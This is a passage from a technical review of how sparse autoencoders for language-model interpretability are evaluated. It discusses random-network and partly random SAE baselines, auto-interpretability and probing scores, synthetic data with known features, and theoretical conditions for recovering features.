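Each average covers only eight latents, too few to rank the versions by fuzzing score. But the difference in entropy in the later layers is large, and in those layers the trained network's latents were, if anything, harder to describe than the random ones. Choosing an SAE for its high average score may therefore mean choosing the one with the most single-token latents.

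In layer 28 of one random version of the network, a latent active on the "&" sign scored a perfect 1.000, and in layer 24 of another, a latent for the word "vegetables" scored 0.960. In layer 20 of the trained network, a latent active on pieces of surnames, such as the start of "Dunham" and "Jolie", scored 0.900 with an entropy of 0.639. None of the 48 random latents printed combines such a high score with such high entropy. The highest entropy among them is 0.367, and that latent scored only 0.660.

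The full samples show the same pattern. In the random versions, the more tokens a latent responded to, the lower its description scored. This relationship was weaker in the trained version, where some latents had both high entropy and a high score. The share of such latents is a better sign of learning than the average score.

Entropy is still only a rough measure of how abstract a latent is. The latent that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't" has an entropy of zero, although it depends on context. High entropy alone is also weak evidence of abstraction, because the noise control has it too.

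The printed examples also cast some doubt on the scores. One latent from a random version has the description "polite expressions of gratitude", but in all five example texts it is active on the letters "cou", in words such as "couple" and "parcourez". Its score was 0.946. Another latent is active on the verb "apply" and is described that way, but it scored only 0.696. The explainer may have been given examples that were not printed, or the scorer may have used some cue besides the description.

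### Why a random network gives sparse, describable latents

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations and test both on toy models. The first is that the input is already in superposition and random layers preserve it. Suppose an activation is a sum of a few feature directions, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions change from the columns of D to those of WD, but the same few entries of z are active. An SAE trained on Wx can therefore find a sparse description just as well as one trained on x, even though W is random.

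This argument covers only a single multiplication, and real layers also contain nonlinear steps. So Heap and colleagues generated data from 512 known features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. They passed this data, and Gaussian noise with the same mean and spread, through a small random network with one hidden layer. They then trained SAEs on the network's inputs and outputs for both datasets.

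On the structured inputs, the SAEs recovered the true directions almost perfectly when the sparsity penalty was in the right range. The random network's outputs have no known directions to compare with, so the comparison used the number of active latents an SAE needed to reach a given explained variance. SAEs needed far fewer for the structured inputs than for the noise inputs, but the difference was small after both had passed through the random network. This supports the second explanation, that random networks can make data look sparsely structured even when the input is not.

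Heap and colleagues repeated the test with real word vectors, using GloVe vectors, which an algorithm learns from how words occur together, and the embeddings of Pythia models. The GloVe vectors were easier to reconstruct sparsely than matched noise, but the difference was smaller than with the artificial data. A random network again made both the vectors and the noise easier to reconstruct. Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more in a full transformer. Their random network also had no attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens.

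But sparse structure alone doesn't explain the high fuzzing scores. A description can succeed only if the latent's activity follows something in the text, and in a random network the obvious candidate is token identity. The noise control, which keeps the trained layers but has no fixed vector for each token, fits this account because it scores at chance. The score therefore depends on a link between the activations and the text, which can exist even in a random network.

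### What the result means for SAEs

The score may not distinguish learned features from those present without training, in which case a high average is no evidence that an SAE has found what a network learned. Alternatively, the SAE may be working correctly, because a random network preserves information about which token it received, and the SAE recovers that information. Heap and colleagues mention this second possibility.

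The two readings are compatible. An SAE can accurately describe both a random network and a trained one, even though the average score fails to show that the trained one contains more. The result rules out the inference, common in papers on SAEs, that a high average score means the features were learned.

The paper's own framing has shifted in this direction. The first version, from January 2025, was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* and reported similarly interpretable latents in random and trained networks. The paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which attributes this similarity to the metrics. The text now makes a weaker claim than the title. It says that scores are similar "in many settings" and explicitly rejects the conclusion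 that SAEs capture nothing extra from trained models.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) had earlier found a different result. It trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer and on a copy with the entries of each weight matrix shuffled. Many latents from the shuffled copy were active on a single token, such as "span" or "nature". The rest were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as computer code, and the researchers could not find sensible interpretations for them. They concluded that training had created richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone. According to Heap and colleagues, auto-interpretability scores in that study also differed between the two networks.

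Heap and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to model size. Their own random versions also scored relatively low in the smallest model, and the gap closed only as models grew. But the studies also differ in method. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on the activations inside the layer, while Heap and colleagues used the residual stream, which carries each token's embedding forward by simple addition and so should make single-token latents easier to find. Bricken and colleagues also examined individual latents to see what training adds, which an average score can hide. Both studies found that single-token latents survive randomisation and more complex ones mostly don't.

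Bricken and colleagues also suggest a test that a random network shouldn't pass. An SAE is trained only on the activations, not on what later parts of the network do with them, so if a latent's effects on the output match its description, the match can't be an artefact of correlations in the text. They had a language model predict from each description which tokens the latent makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

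### Running the control

The choice of randomisation depends on the claim. To test whether training matters, the best default is to re-randomise every matrix, including the embeddings, while keeping its mean and variance. Shuffling the entries, as Bricken and colleagues did, is stricter because it keeps the exact values and changes only their arrangement. Keeping the learned embeddings helps test claims about what the later layers compute, because a high score could come from the embeddings alone. Only step 0 is a real earlier state of the network, but any difference between it and the trained model may partly reflect differences in weight scale.

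The procedure is then:

1. Make several random copies of the network with different seeds, plus one noise control to check that the score falls to chance.
2. Train the same SAE design on each, with the same layer, text, dictionary size and number of tokens. A TopK SAE keeps L0 equal automatically. For a ReLU SAE, adjust the sparsity penalty until L0 matches.
3. Write new descriptions for each SAE and score them with the same models and the same mix of active and inactive texts. Report how many latents are never active.
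4. Compare the scores separately for latents with low and high token entropy, as well as overall.

Heap and colleagues needed about one hour on a single A100 GPU for each version of their two smallest models, 10 hours for the 1-billion-parameter model and 70 for the largest. Researchers have shown on chess and protein models that the same control works with labelled concepts instead of descriptions.

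Scoring more latents lets the comparison detect smaller gaps. Fuzzing scores for the 16 published trained latents have a standard deviation of about 0.11. With that spread and 100 latents per SAE, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.016, so a gap below roughly 0.03 could easily be chance. With 1,000 latents, the limit falls to about 0.01, ignoring any variation between random copies of the network.

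If the gap is small, the average score should not count as evidence of learned features. The trained network's SAE may still be useful, so the next step is to look for latents that the random copies lack. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* suggests designing the test so that the easy answer fails. For text, that means using inactive examples that contain the same token as the active ones, as with the "stop" latent. Latents that are active on every occurrence of a token have no such examples and belong in a separate group.

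A large gap shows that something about the trained weights made the latents easier to describe on average. If it persists among latents with high entropy, token identity is unlikely to explain it. But a gap between averages doesn't validate any particular latent, since the trained network's SAE also has single-token latents and wrong descriptions. It also doesn't show that the network uses what a latent describes.

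## Control two: hold parts of the SAE at random values

Randomising the network tests whether a score depends on anything the network learned. A second control keeps the trained network and randomises part of the SAE, to test whether the score depends on what the SAE learned. The two controls can give different results because a trained network's activations hold a lot of information about the text, and even a random direction picks up some of it.

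### SAE latents compared with random directions

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, made an early comparison of this kind on the residual stream of a small Pythia model. They scored 150 SAE latents per layer and the same number of random directions, setting the directions' negative activations to zero so that they behaved more like latents. They also scored the individual coordinates of the residual stream and the directions found by principal component analysis and independent component analysis (ICA). GPT-4 wrote each description from five excerpts, and GPT-3.5 used it to simulate activations on ten others, five with strong activations and five chosen at random.

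The SAE latents scored far higher than random directions in the early layers, but the advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4 ICA did about as well, and in the final layer the SAE was barely ahead of the alternatives. Every method scored lower when the test used only random excerpts, but the SAE latents stayed ahead, again mostly in the early layers. The coordinates of the residual stream were no easier to describe than random directions.

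An SAE latent stays inactive below a threshold and a plain direction doesn't, which could have made the comparison unfair. Cunningham and colleagues checked this and report that the threshold does not explain the advantage. However, their random directions involved no training. A stricter control would give the random parts every other benefit of an SAE, including a large dictionary, a matched L0 and other parts trained to work with them.

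### Three partly random SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues built three such controls. Each is an ordinary SAE, trained in the ordinary way, except for one part:

| Baseline | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen Decoder | Learned | Random directions that never change |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | Learned | Learned, but each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start |
| Frozen Encoder | Random directions that never change, with learned thresholds | Learned |

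They reason that an SAE's decomposition consists of its decoder directions and its activation patterns. If SAEs do well because they learn meaningful features, an SAE that can't learn one of these two parts should do much worse.

The random directions come in two versions. The "iso" version draws them evenly from all directions. The "cov" version favours the directions in which the real activations vary most, so it already contains some information about the data. The main results use whichever version worked better, which was cov for the Frozen Decoder and iso for the other two.

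The experiments cover layers 12 and 19 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of 32 in Llama-3-8B. Korznikov and colleagues trained BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs on 500 million tokens of web text, with L0 between 80 and 320. The numbers below are for an L0 of 160.

### Results for each baseline

The paper's abstract compares the baselines with fully trained SAEs on auto-interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). These figures don't all describe the same baseline. The probing figure belongs to the Frozen Decoder and the editing figure to the Soft-Frozen Decoder, as the full results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma show:

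| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No baseline comes close to the fully trained SAE in every column. The Frozen Decoder is nearest on probing but loses most of the editing score, and the Soft-Frozen Decoder does the reverse.

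Explained variance understates the differences between the reconstructions. The fully trained SAE leaves 14.8% of the variance unexplained. The Soft-Frozen Decoder leaves 21.5%, which is 45% more error, and the other two leave about three or more times as much error as the fully trained SAE.

Guessing scores 0.50 on probing, so it is better to compare the SAEs by how far they score above 0.50. With one latent, the Frozen Decoder keeps 87% of the fully trained SAE's margin over guessing, the Soft-Frozen Decoder 72% and the Frozen Encoder 62%. From repeated tests of another SAE on the same layer, Chanin calculated that two single runs of this test need to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. By that standard, the Frozen Decoder's gap of 0.029 from the fully trained SAE could be noise, while the gaps for the other two baselines are large enough to be reliable. Korznikov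 and colleagues acknowledge that all three baselines fall further behind with five latents, and suggest that learned latents complement one another better.

The auto-interpretability test used 200 random latents per SAE, excluding those that were almost never active. GPT-4o-mini described each latent from up to 15 of its strongest examples, then classified 50 texts that activated the latent and 50 that didn't. The Soft-Frozen Decoder averaged 0.88 and the fully trained SAE 0.90. Roughly 30% of the Frozen Encoder's latents scored above 0.7. That is far behind the fully trained SAE on this test, since an average of 0.90 requires at least two thirds of latents to score above 0.7.

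Korznikov and colleagues also tested the differences for statistical significance, with 30 comparisons per metric across five versions of the baselines (counting both ways of drawing random directions), two SAE designs and three layers. Full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, and in 20 or 21 of the 30 for single-latent probing and for causal editing. It is therefore too strong to say that the baselines as a group match full training. That claim fits the Soft-Frozen Decoder best. On Llama, for example, that baseline was significantly worse than full training in reconstruction but not in probing or editing.

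A difference that isn't significant may still be real, especially when scores vary a lot. The causal-editing score of the fully trained SAE in the table has a standard deviation of 0.049, so only large differences can reach significance. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports a standard deviation of only 0.009 across five training seeds for SAEs on the same layer, although those SAEs took rescaled activations as input.

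### What the scores can detect when only the decoder is random

Auto-interpretability and sparse probing both depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Neither test uses the decoder, so replacing a trained SAE's entire decoder with random numbers would not change either score.

The Frozen Decoder and the Soft-Frozen Decoder both have a fully trained encoder, with about 170 million learned weights for Gemma. Their good scores show that an encoder can learn describable activation patterns even when paired with a poor decoder. Researchers therefore can't use a high score to judge the decoder directions, which they often treat as the features themselves. But these results don't show that SAEs get high scores without learning.

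The Frozen Encoder is the relevant baseline for that claim, because a random direction and a threshold determine each latent's activation pattern. It has the lowest single-latent probing score of the three baselines, and only a minority of its latents have good descriptions. This agrees with what Cunningham and colleagues found for random directions.

The minority of latents that score above 0.7 is still too large to be luck. On a test with 100 texts, the score from random guessing has a standard deviation of 0.05, so a score above 0.7 would almost never happen by chance. One Frozen Encoder latent was active on the names of sports teams. A random direction can evidently separate some kinds of text in a trained network's activations, much as a random network can separate tokens. A few well-described latents therefore don't prove that an SAE works, because a random encoder can be expected to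 produce a few as well.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute the probing results to scale. They argue that among tens of thousands of latents, some will align with any given concept by chance. This is plausible for the Frozen Encoder, because probing selects the best latent from the whole dictionary. They also apply this explanation to auto-interpretability, where it fits less well. The auto-interpretability score is an average over randomly sampled latents, and a bigger dictionary gives more chances to find a good latent without making the typical one better. Cunningham and colleagues found similar average scores across dictionary sizes, including dictionaries with fewer latents than the activations have dimensions.

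A random encoder can also perform poorly. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses SAE latents to find corresponding items in different symbolic systems, such as knowledge graphs or libraries of formal mathematics. As a control, the study replaces the encoder with a random one that has the same sparsity and number of latents (131,072), and gives extra weight to rare latents in both cases. The random version did worse than the network's ordinary activations on all 16 comparisons, so neither size nor sparsity can explain the trained SAE's advantage there.

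### How far a soft-frozen decoder can move

The Soft-Frozen Decoder has the best overall results, so the case against SAEs rests heavily on how random it really is.

Korznikov and colleagues designed it to test a hypothesis they call lazy training, in which an SAE reduces its error by slightly adjusting random directions, without learning new ones. They had seen a JumpReLU SAE reach an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of its training, when most decoder directions were still close to where they began. Explained variance was 0.82 after 10% of training and 0.86 at the end. They chose the limit of 0.8 to allow about as much movement as they had seen.

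They support this with a probability bound. Suppose a true feature points in some arbitrary direction. The chance that it lies within a cosine of τ of at least one of m random starting directions in n dimensions is at most

m · exp(−nτ²/2)

For τ = 0.8, n = 2,304 and m = 73,728, this is about 5 × 10⁻³¹⁶, so a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of pointing exactly at a feature chosen in advance. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that its good scores must come from combining nearly fixed random directions.

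The bound is correct, but it only covers exact alignment. A different calculation, which is not in their paper, shows how close a latent can get. Let w be a latent's starting direction and f a feature perpendicular to it, both of length 1. The latent may move to

v = 0.8w + 0.6f

This vector also has length 1. Its cosine with w is 0.8, so it satisfies the constraint, and its cosine with f is 0.6. Every latent can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with any feature perpendicular to its starting direction.

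The cosine between f and a random direction in 2,304 dimensions averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1/√2304, or about 0.021. The largest of 73,728 such cosines is typically a little over four standard deviations, or about 0.09. If the latent with that cosine then moves as far towards f as the constraint allows, its cosine with f rises to 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.996, or about 0.67.

The square of the cosine is the share of a feature's squared length that one latent can reconstruct. That share is 0.8% for the best of the random directions and 45% for the same latent after it has moved. Several latents together can reconstruct more. If four latents that start in unrelated directions all move towards f and are equally active, their random parts partly cancel, and their sum has a cosine of 0.83 with f.

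By the standard that Korznikov and colleagues use on artificial data, where a true feature counts as recovered only at a cosine above 0.8, a single latent at 0.67 has still failed. But it is a long way from random. The limit would have to be much tighter to keep latents near chance:

| Minimum cosine with the start | Largest possible cosine with a perpendicular feature |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 |
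| 0.95 | 0.31 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 |
| 0.996 | 0.09 |

The observation behind the lazy-training hypothesis also covers only the first tenth of training. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu followed SAEs for much longer and compared runs from different random seeds. On a small network trained to do arithmetic, reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20. At that point, the decoder directions of different runs were no more alike than random ones. They then grew more alike for over a thousand epochs, until the average cosine similarity between closest matches was 0.73, or 2.44 times the random level. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, similarity eventually reached more than four times the random level.

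This supports one half of the argument. An SAE can achieve good reconstruction before its directions have settled, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that it has found anything stable. But the same evidence goes against the idea that the directions stay near their random starts, as do the results of Korznikov and colleagues. Their soft-frozen JumpReLU SAE finished with an explained variance of 0.79, slightly below what the unconstrained SAE had reached after 5% of its training, so some directions apparently need to move further than the constraint permits.

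Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared the effects of latents from different training runs on two image models. Li removed a latent's contribution from one layer, separately removed its closest match in an SAE trained from another seed, and counted the pair as a success if both removals changed the network's output in nearly the same way. Between 12% and 70% of pairs succeeded, depending on the model and layer. No pairs succeeded when the second SAE had a frozen random decoder.

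The frozen decoder's zero successes are less informative than they look, because it was almost certain to fail. In these image models, the best match among several thousand random directions has a cosine of only about 0.13 with a trained one. Li's formula for the error at the edited layer then gives at least 0.98, and a success requires 0.25 or less. Li also shuffled the matches among trained latents and again found no successes. The successes between trained SAEs are more important, because latents that had stayed at unrelated random starts could not have produced them.

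### Causal-editing scores near 0.5

The causal-editing score averages Cause and Isolation, so an edit that does nothing scores 0.5 (0 on Cause and 1 on Isolation). Two SAEs that both score about 0.5 may be alike only in that their edits don't work.

One failed training run shows this. On Llama, a JumpReLU SAE with a frozen decoder collapsed. Its explained variance was 0.000 and its probing accuracy was 0.500, so it had encoded nothing useful, but its causal-editing score was 0.485. The scores of the working BatchTopK SAEs on the three layers were:

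| SAE | Gemma, layer 12 | Gemma, layer 19 | Llama, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.720 | 0.512 | 0.533 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.554 | 0.493 | 0.491 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.728 | 0.509 | 0.519 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.641 | 0.492 | 0.492 |

In two of the three layers, the fully trained SAE scores barely higher than the collapsed one. The small gaps between the fully trained SAE and the baselines there can't show that learning is unnecessary, because no SAE scored much above the collapsed one. Korznikov and colleagues report that the best baseline on Llama scores 2.7% below the fully trained SAE. But the fully trained SAE scores only 0.048 above the collapsed one, and the best baseline loses 0.014 of that gain.

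Layer 12 of Gemma is the only informative case. There, the Frozen Decoder keeps a quarter of the fully trained SAE's margin above 0.5, the Frozen Encoder keeps nearly two thirds, and the Soft-Frozen Decoder slightly exceeds the full margin. The Frozen Encoder's result is the most surprising because its activation patterns are random. This may be partly because there are so many latents that training the mask can produce a workable combination even from random ones.

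Scores can fall below 0.5. A Frozen Encoder with cov directions scored 0.400 on the same layer, where its explained variance was only 0.112. An SAE that reconstructs this badly can damage other answers without making the intended change.

Reporting Cause and Isolation separately removes most of the ambiguity. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, one SAE's overall score of 0.717 is the average of 0.698 for Cause and 0.736 for Isolation, so its edits usually worked and usually left other answers alone. But the separate scores are noisier than their average. Chanin puts the smallest reliable difference between two single runs at 0.075 for Cause and 0.004 for the overall score.

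### What Korznikov and colleagues conclude

Korznikov and colleagues have become more cautious in their conclusions. They ended their February 2026 abstract by saying that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms, and a summary posted with it on the website Hugging Face described SAEs as "barely better than random baselines". In their abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, they conclude instead that current metrics cannot certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They write in the paper that they are trying to improve evaluation standards, not judging SAEs as a paradigm, and that an SAE design that clearly beat their baselines would provide stronger evidence of feature learning.

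The baselines show that an SAE with a random or partly random decoder can still reconstruct well, get high auto-interpretability scores and do well on single-latent probing. They don't show that trained SAEs learn nothing, because fully trained SAEs usually did better and the most successful baseline still had a great deal of freedom to learn. The separate finding that most SAE designs recover few of the true features in artificial data doesn't depend on these baselines.

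Chanin cites the result as one of several failures of SAE benchmarks and describes his own audit as complementary. He repeats the general claim that random baselines match trained SAEs, without distinguishing between the three baselines. He also found a more basic problem with two SAEBench metrics that measure how removing selected latents affects classifiers. At some settings, both scores got worse as the SAE trained. Researchers can check for this using saved checkpoints from a normal training run, without any extra training.

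### The protocol for new SAE designs

Korznikov and colleagues recommend four steps for anyone who uses the standard metrics to argue that a new kind of SAE learns meaningful features:

1. Train all three baselines alongside the new SAE, with the same data and hyperparameters. Draw the random directions with the cov method for the Frozen Decoder and the iso method for the other two.
2. Evaluate the new SAE and the baselines on every metric that the argument relies on.
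3. Use several random seeds where possible, to check that the gaps are stable.
4. Interpret the gap on each metric separately, without combining them into a single pass or fail.

Each SAE in their study took about 12 hours on one A100 GPU, so a single set of baselines adds about 36 hours.

The fourth step matters most, and it should apply to the baselines as well as the metrics. The Frozen Encoder is the relevant baseline for claims about when latents are active, and the Frozen Decoder for claims about decoder directions, on metrics that use the decoder. The Soft-Frozen Decoder is harder to interpret at a limit of 0.8. A limit of 0.99 or higher would come much closer to testing whether small adjustments are enough.

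Each baseline also needs a check that it trained properly, since the collapsed Llama run would have made any new design look good. As with random networks, L0 has to match. In one of Li's settings, where a penalty enforced sparsity, freezing the decoder raised the number of active latents per image token from 223 to 929. Gaps in probing and causal editing should be measured from the score of an SAE that has encoded nothing, which is close to 0.5 on both tests.

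## Ground truth by construction: synthetic data with known features

Researchers can use synthetic data to check which latents are right, because they choose the true features and know exactly when each one is active. Random controls don't allow this check, though they can show that a score means less than it seems to.

### Generating the data

The basic recipe has four steps:

1. Choose a number of dimensions and a number of features, and draw a random direction of length 1 for each feature.
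2. Give each feature a probability of being active.
3. For each sample, decide at random which features are active and how strongly.
4. Multiply the direction of each active feature by its strength, and add up the results.

For example, if features 1 and 3 are active with strengths 2 and 0.5, the artificial activation is 2f₁ + 0.5f₃.

The choices in steps 1 to 3 determine how hard the task is. More active features per sample mean more interference, and an SAE can easily miss a faint feature. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets each active feature's strength to a fixed minimum plus a random amount, so none falls below that minimum.

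### Measuring recovery

The simplest measure is best-match cosine, the highest cosine similarity between a true feature and any decoder direction. The overall score is either the average over all true features or the share of them above a threshold, such as 0.8. One latent can be the best match for several features.

One-to-one matching rules this out by allowing each latent to match only one feature. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity, and researchers call the average over the pairs the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). In this example, each number is the cosine between a true feature and a decoder direction:

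| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Feature 2 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Feature 3 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.85 |

Taking each feature's best match gives 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, which average 0.90, but this counts latent 1 twice. The best one-to-one pairing matches each latent to the feature with the same number, for an average of (0.95 + 0.30 + 0.85) / 3 = 0.70. The lower number is more accurate because the SAE has no separate latent for feature 2.

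Double counting on this scale can only happen when the true features resemble each other. If latent 1 has cosines of 0.95 and 0.90 with two features, those features must have a cosine of at least 0.72 with each other. If they were perpendicular, no latent could have a cosine above 0.71 with both.

One-to-one matching can also mislead when the SAE has fewer latents than there are features. The score averages over only as many features as there are latents, so an SAE with 4,096 perfect latents would score 1.0 on data with 16,384 features, despite missing three quarters of them.

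Many studies also ignore the sign of the cosine. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how this can mislead when two features point in opposite directions. A latent for one feature then matches both perfectly, but an encoder that passes only positive values will never activate that latent for the other feature.

Researchers use firing F1 to measure how closely a latent's activity matches a feature's presence. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the latent's activations where the feature is present, and recall, the share of the feature's occurrences where the latent is active. Suppose a feature is present in 100 of 10,000 samples, and its latent is active on 80 samples, 60 of which contain the feature. Precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60, and F1 is 0.67. Accuracy would be 99.4%, because in most samples the feature is absent and the latent is inactive.

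### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov and colleagues ran a test of this kind alongside their partly random baselines. Earlier synthetic studies had typically used about two features per dimension, while SAEs for language models often have 32 or more latents per dimension. The team therefore placed 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They gave every SAE the advantage of settings that matched these true values, exactly 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, which no one can do with a real model because the true values are unknown.

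In one version of the data, every feature is active on 0.625% of samples. In the other, the frequencies have a long tail, from about 6% of samples down to 3 in a million. A feature counts as recovered if its best-match cosine similarity is above 0.8.

| SAE design | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, long-tailed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

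When the features were equally frequent, BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200. The three unsuccessful designs still had an explained variance of around 0.67. On the long-tailed data, all four designs had an explained variance of about 0.71, even though TopK found several times as many features as the others.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its limit of 20 active latents on every sample, which leaves less room for alternative solutions than BatchTopK, which enforces the limit only on average. But TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma-2-2B, where partly random versions of it remained competitive with the fully trained one. The researchers conclude that its success was an artefact of the simplified data.

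A rough calculation, which is not in their paper, shows how crowded this space is. Suppose an encoder measures each feature by projecting the activation onto that feature's true direction. An active feature gives a reading of about 1, but interference from other active features adds noise to every reading, with a standard deviation of nearly 0.5. Since about 3,180 features are inactive, more than 50 of them will typically give readings above 1, and only about 6 of the 20 highest readings will belong to active features. TopK's latents could therefore have nearly perfect decoder directions and still be active at the wrong times, which best-match cosine can't detect.

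### Why rare features are lost

An SAE is trained to reduce its average error, and a latent for a rare feature reduces the error only on the few samples where that feature occurs. In the long-tailed data, the most common features occur about 20,000 times as often as the rarest.

The frequencies are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, from 10^−5.5 to 10^−1.2. The most frequent fraction q of the features therefore accounts for about

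1 − 10^(−4.3q)

of all feature activations. The top 8% of features account for 55%, the top 43% for 98.6% and the top half for 99.3%. An SAE could ignore the rarer half of the features entirely and lose less than 1% of the variance. It can reduce its error more by using those latents for combinations of common features, like the "red triangle" latent in the earlier example.

The results fit this account, since all four designs recovered almost exclusively the most frequent features. Matryoshka recovered somewhat more medium-frequency features but missed some of the most frequent ones. A recovery rate of 8% therefore understates how well these designs describe typical activations and overstates how likely they are to find a rare concept. Studies should report recovery separately for common and rare features.

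### When reconstruction favours the wrong features

Besides rarity, setting L0 too low can also cause problems. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that SAEs with too low an L0 learned wrong features even on much easier data, where the features were perpendicular and there was therefore no superposition.

The paper's smallest example has five features in 20 dimensions, with two active on average. One feature tends to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. A second SAE started at the correct solution but had an L0 of 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each picked up a component of the feature they occur with. When the correlations were negative, this component was negative.

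A larger example, with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, compares a trained SAE with one built from the true features, both with an L0 of 5. The trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, and the correct one had 4.88. With too few active latents to represent every active feature, a latent that represents a mixture of features reduces the error more than one that represents a single feature. Researchers who compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction against sparsity, a standard method, would therefore reject the correct SAE.

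Too high an L0 also produced mixtures, although many latents stayed correct. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose choosing the L0 that minimises the overlap between decoder directions and a typical activation, which requires no ground truth. If latents are pure, most decoder directions should have almost no such overlap. In the toy data, the minimum fell at the true L0. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

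### What theory says about recovery

Mathematicians studied this problem as sparse dictionary learning long before SAEs. The two unknowns are the dictionary of true directions and the sparse code, which lists the active features and their strengths.

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains a classic result that, for a known dictionary, a code with at most m active features is unique if the spark is greater than 2m. Two different codes of this kind for the same activation would differ by a combination of at most 2m directions that adds up to zero, which is impossible when the spark is greater than 2m.

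Korznikov and colleagues' data pass this test. Any 100 random directions in 100 dimensions are almost certainly independent, so the spark is 101 and codes with up to 50 active features are unique. Three of the four SAE designs still failed. The guarantee applies to exact reconstruction with the right dictionary, but these SAEs had to learn the dictionary and left about a third of the variance unexplained. Uniqueness also doesn't mean a simple encoder can find the code.

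Learning the dictionary requires stronger conditions. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove that the features are identifiable, apart from small errors and differences in scale and order, under these conditions:

- Each sample contains only a few features.
- Features are reasonably strong when present.
- Their directions are nearly perpendicular.
- No feature occurs too often in the samples that contain another.

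For n features, the co-occurrence in the last condition must be well below 1/√n. In a simulation with 256 features, where the limit is 1/16, or about 6%, recovery fell sharply as co-occurrence approached that limit. Concepts in a hierarchy break this condition completely, because every text about golden retrievers is also about dogs.

Chen and colleagues also prove that a modified training method recovers every feature, provided the SAE is wide enough and the features are balanced. Features are balanced when the rarest isn't too much rarer than the most common, and the permitted ratio between their frequencies grows only slowly with the number of features. The theorem therefore gives little assurance of recovery on data where frequencies differ by a factor of 20,000.

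An SAE can have exactly the right feature directions and still give the wrong activations. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows this for a simplified SAE without offsets, using three features in two dimensions. The first feature has its own axis, and the other two point in opposite directions along the second axis. If the three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the opposing two mostly cancel and leave 0.2. The SAE then outputs 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so it misses the third feature and ranks the strongest below the weakest. The paper proves full recovery only when features are so sparse that almost no sample contains two of them.

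In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) study the weaker requirement that two training runs on the same data give nearly the same directions and codes. They prove that this holds if both runs reconstruct the data well, latents that occur together are distinct enough, and the combinations of active latents are varied enough. They also prove that two SAEs can share a dictionary and still activate different latents on the same input.

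Their experiment with 4,096 artificial concepts in 768 dimensions shows this gap in practice. Overlap here is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either:

| SAE design | Cosine between matched directions | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 11% |
| TopK with negative activations allowed | 0.94 | 49% |
| As above, with a slower search replacing the encoder | 0.94 | 91% |

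The strengths in these data can be negative, which partly explains the poor result for ordinary TopK. But the last two rows use the same decoders, so the simple encoder must cause most of the remaining disagreement. An encoder that works in several steps, together with a penalty on overlapping directions, raised the overlap to 99.7%. On activations from Pythia-160M, however, that version reached only 38%, slightly less than ordinary TopK's 40%.

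Agreement between runs is necessary for recovery but doesn't prove it. In *Sparse but Wrong*, the mixed features give a lower training loss than the true ones, so separate runs could make the same mistake.

### SynthSAEBench: adding hierarchy and correlation

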